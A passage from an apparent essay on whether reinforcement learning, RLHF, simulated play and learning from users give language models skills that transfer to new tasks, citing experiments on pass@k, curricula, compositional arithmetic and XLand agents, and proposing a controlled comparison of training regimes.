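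More attempts at each problem help because a model can learn from a rare success only if it occurs during training. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average. If it makes attempts in groups of 16, 97% of the groups contain no success, and the model learns nothing about the problem from them. With groups of 512, only 36% contain no success.

A teacher can also help a model succeed more often. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve. They picked 20 problems near that limit, half just inside it and half just outside, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions. Then they ran ordinary RL and repeated the whole process twice. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered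 it by 0.5 points.

The new ideas here came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that RL discovers them unaided. But 20 solutions per round is few enough that expert users could plausibly supply them. They would have to write much more than they do now, since a typical correction in WildChat is too short to work through a problem the model has failed to solve in 256 attempts.

There is also evidence that skill transfers from short tasks to longer ones. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a model that planned routes through pictured mazes. Before RL, it almost never managed a route of more than two steps. After RL, it managed about six, including lengths at which the original model had failed in all of 512 attempts, though the gain faded at around eight steps.

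### What the model has to know first

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of RL depends on what the model can already do, so the dispute has no single answer. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit numbers. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, the first gives 82134, and the second then gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations in sequence.

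Qu taught small models both operations separately, until they performed each almost perfectly, then gave some of them worked examples of the operations in combination. Every model then went through the same RL, which rewarded only a completely correct solution. These are the pass@1 results on new combinations for one of them, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training before RL | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
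| Each operation on its own | 0% | 0% |
| Same, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Same, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |

Knowing both operations wasn't enough, because RL had nothing to reinforce unless the model occasionally solved a complete problem. A model from Google's Gemma family went from 0% to 47.6% without any combined examples, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL began. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to work.

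*Select and Improve* (2026) found something similar with reasoning strategies. It fine-tuned models on solutions that reasoned forwards, backwards or in a mixture of the two. The best direction varied between problems. After RL, a model that had seen only one direction mastered the problems that direction suited and made essentially no progress on the rest. The model that had seen both learned which to use and solved nearly every problem. RL selected and improved strategies that the models had already learned from the examples.

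Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained a model with 100 million weights from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL on more problems of that length improved the model's first attempts but not its pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond the pretraining range, improved pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20. This benefit disappeared when the RL problems were far too hard.

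They also varied the setting of the problems. The same calculation can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data used the second setting, RL on many problems in that setting didn't make the model good at them. When 1% did, in the form of the simplest two-operation problems, RL transferred the skill to problems with as many as 20 operations.

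This result is encouraging for learning from users, because a large language model's training data includes at least some text about almost every occupation. The model may therefore already have a rudimentary form of most skills that people will ask it to practise. The experiment doesn't show whether the same threshold applies to skills such as calming an angry client, which don't break down into a few arithmetic operations.

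Applying RL earlier in training can also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to unfinished pretrained models and found that both pass@1 and pass@32 improved on school mathematics. The usual order, with imitation before RL, tends to improve first attempts without widening the range of problems the model can solve. Among these models, those with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it.

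### Play in simulated worlds

In 2021 DeepMind tried to produce general skill through RL without any human text by training agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment in which a program invents games. An agent might have to hide from an opponent or put a purple ball near a yellow block. Each agent played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The agents then made some progress in almost every new game that DeepMind generated for testing. With half an hour of further training, they also learned some harder games that an agent starting from scratch couldn't learn.

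In 2023, DeepMind presented a second agent that learned even faster. It remembered its earlier attempts at an unfamiliar game and improved within a few tries, about as quickly as human players did, without any change to its weights. It had learned how to experiment by training on a huge variety of games.

These agents are some of the best evidence that training can produce general skill, in the sense of learning quickly, and they were trained without users. But every new game had the same kinds of simple objects and the same physics. The experiments don't show that an agent that learns to move blocks quickly would also learn tax law quickly. Qian and colleagues' simulated users are a step towards practising useful work in this way, though their model improved much less in the three environments it hadn't practised in.

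Play can also transfer preferences that nobody intended. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned to reach one object and then, in a second stage, a different one. When the agents later had to choose between objects in unfamiliar combinations, features of the first goal still attracted them, even if the second stage had never rewarded those features. Reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

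The mazes are very simple, but the results are a reason for caution about training a model on users' approval and expecting a later stage to remove any bad habits. They also mean that a regime's effect may depend on the training that came before it, which makes regimes harder to rank.

### What RLHF adds besides style

Lambert argues that style is part of what makes information useful, since a good retelling of familiar history can become a bestseller. He is responding to critics who have often dismissed RLHF as a way of changing a model's style. One of his examples of preference training that people valued is Starling Beta, a small model that another group had already trained for conversation. After further RLHF, it rose ten places in Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models' answers. Its answers got longer, but in a way that helped readers.

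Lambert also makes clear that such gains can transfer poorly. Many models improved enormously on automatic tests of conversation without improving similarly in Chatbot Arena, which is harder to game. Preference training can also damage mathematics and programming if developers push it too far. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2023 that preference training had improved human ratings of its early models but lowered their benchmark scores. The Olmo 3 team chose a final version of its open model that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that did best on conversation.

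RLHF can therefore improve more than the style of an answer, but most of the benefit is in the kinds of exchange that annotators judged. In the Amazon run, for example, RLHF improved creative writing but hardly changed performance in mathematics. Training on the approval of real users relies on a similar signal, so its benefits probably transfer about as far.

### The record of 2026

The strongest models improved far more in 2026 than any of these experiments would suggest. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, rose steeply, reaching 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. The time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation, also rose steeply. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model is estimated to complete half the time.

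These models seem to learn something in training that transfers to new problems. A task that takes a person a full day involves many decisions that nobody has written down in advance, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain all of the models' performance.

A model's time horizon can grow without new skills, though. Suppose a task is a series of steps, the model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The model then has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, that length doubles to about 138 steps, even though the model has learned no new skills. The improvement in reliability that Yue and colleagues found could therefore greatly increase the length of tasks a model can finish. Real models can also notice and repair mistakes, so the actual relationship is less simple.

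It is hard to determine which part of a model's training produced the skill that transfers. OpenAI and Anthropic name some of what they use, such as RL, crowd workers' choices and information from users. But outsiders can't tell from these disclosures how much of each the companies used, or what the model could do before that training.

Suppose a company releases a model that scores 40 points higher than its last one. Between the two releases, the company doubled the pretraining text, built thousands of new RL environments and trained on a million users' corrections. It also wrote better software to manage the model's context, which isn't training. The corrections might account for 20 of the 40 points, or for none. They might even have lowered the score by 5 points, with the new environments more than making up the loss. The total gain isn't enough to work out how much each of the four changes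 contributed, especially if some of them work only in combination.

The same secrecy makes it hard to know which tests are unfamiliar to a model. A high score on a new game is evidence of far transfer if the model has practised only mathematics and programming, but much weaker evidence if the company built a thousand similar games for it to practise on.

Uneven ability, which Reed attributes to uneven practice, is some evidence against wide transfer. So is the K2 team's use of five separate experts, which would have been unnecessary if RL in one area reliably improved the other four. But a model can transfer a great deal and still be uneven. If practice in programming improves every other skill a third as much as it improves programming, the gap will grow even though every skill improves. The unevenness shows that transfer is incomplete, and the gains of 2026 suggest that some skill does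 transfer.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could learn much more by giving copies of one model different kinds of training. The closest existing attempt is part of Zhang and colleagues' study. They gave their small model either more text prediction or RL, or a mixture, on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and estimated the cost of RL in equivalent tokens of text:

T ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L

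Here N is the number of problems, r is the number of attempts at each and L is the length of an attempt. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens, one problem takes as much compute as training on 20,480 tokens of text, so the compute for training on a billion tokens would cover about 49,000 problems.

Training mostly on text prediction, with a little RL, gave the best first attempts on problems of the practised length. Training mostly with RL worked better on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where including some text prediction beat RL alone by 10.8%. The compute budgets may not match exactly. If each of the 100 updates in the RL-only run used 1,024 problems, the formula implies that run used about twice as much compute as training on the billion tokens of text. The experiment also had no users and tested only word problems.

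A decisive experiment would start with identical copies of one capable model whose pretraining data are public, and use the same amount of computing to train each. One copy would continue with text prediction, and the others would train through imitation, RLHF, RLVR, simulated worlds or conversations with real users. The user-trained copy would need a control that rewrote its answers to the same requests without seeing any replies. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, rewriting alone produced most of the gain.

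After training, a separate team would choose tests from kinds of task that none of the copies had practised. If the training included programming, law and cooking, the tests might include bookkeeping, planning a laboratory experiment and an invented board game. The team would record pass@1 to measure reliability and pass@256 to measure range. It would also count how many corrections each copy needed to become competent at a new task, because a model can start with a higher score and still learn slowly.

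When comparing training regimes, the number of kinds of task matters more than the number of questions. Suppose one regime's advantage over another varies between kinds of task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With only 5 kinds, the average advantage has a standard error of about 4.5 points, no matter how many questions each kind contains. For a true advantage of 3 points to be twice the standard error, the comparison would need about 45 kinds.

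If each regime gets the same amount of computing, the user-trained copy might run out of feedback long before it uses up its share, because users' replies are scarce and take little computing to process. A second round could also compare the regimes fairly by giving each the same number of hours of human help, whether from users, paid annotators or the engineers who build environments. That would show whether a model learns more from an hour of a user's time than from an hour of an engineer's.

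If the user-trained copy beat its twin on bookkeeping and board games, the fifth premise would have its first direct support. If it won only on conversations like those it had trained on, users would still be good for teaching models what users want. Companies with millions of users could run this experiment most easily, but they have little commercial reason to train several inferior models to publish the result.

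Until somebody does, the evidence for each regime comes from different models and different tests:

| Regime | Signal | Best evidence of transfer | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token in a text | With 1% exposure to a new setting, later RL succeeded there (Zhang and colleagues) | Correct solutions may be too rare to use without further training |
| Imitation of examples | Worked solutions | A model taught by a stronger one beat its base at every number of attempts (Yue and colleagues) | Narrow examples made results worse when the rules changed (Chu and colleagues) |
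| RLHF | Annotators' preferences | A small model rose ten places in Chatbot Arena (Lambert) | Can harm mathematics and programming |
| RLVR | A program's check of the result | Skills carried over to new rules (Chu and colleagues) and longer problems (Zhang and colleagues) | Needs occasional success to begin with (Qu) |
| Play in simulated worlds | Rewards in invented games | DeepMind's 2023 agent learned new games in a few attempts | Training and tests shared one kind of world |
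| Learning from users | Replies, edits and reactions | RLHI improved science answers after corrections in mathematics | Those corrections were simulated, with no comparison to rewriting alone |
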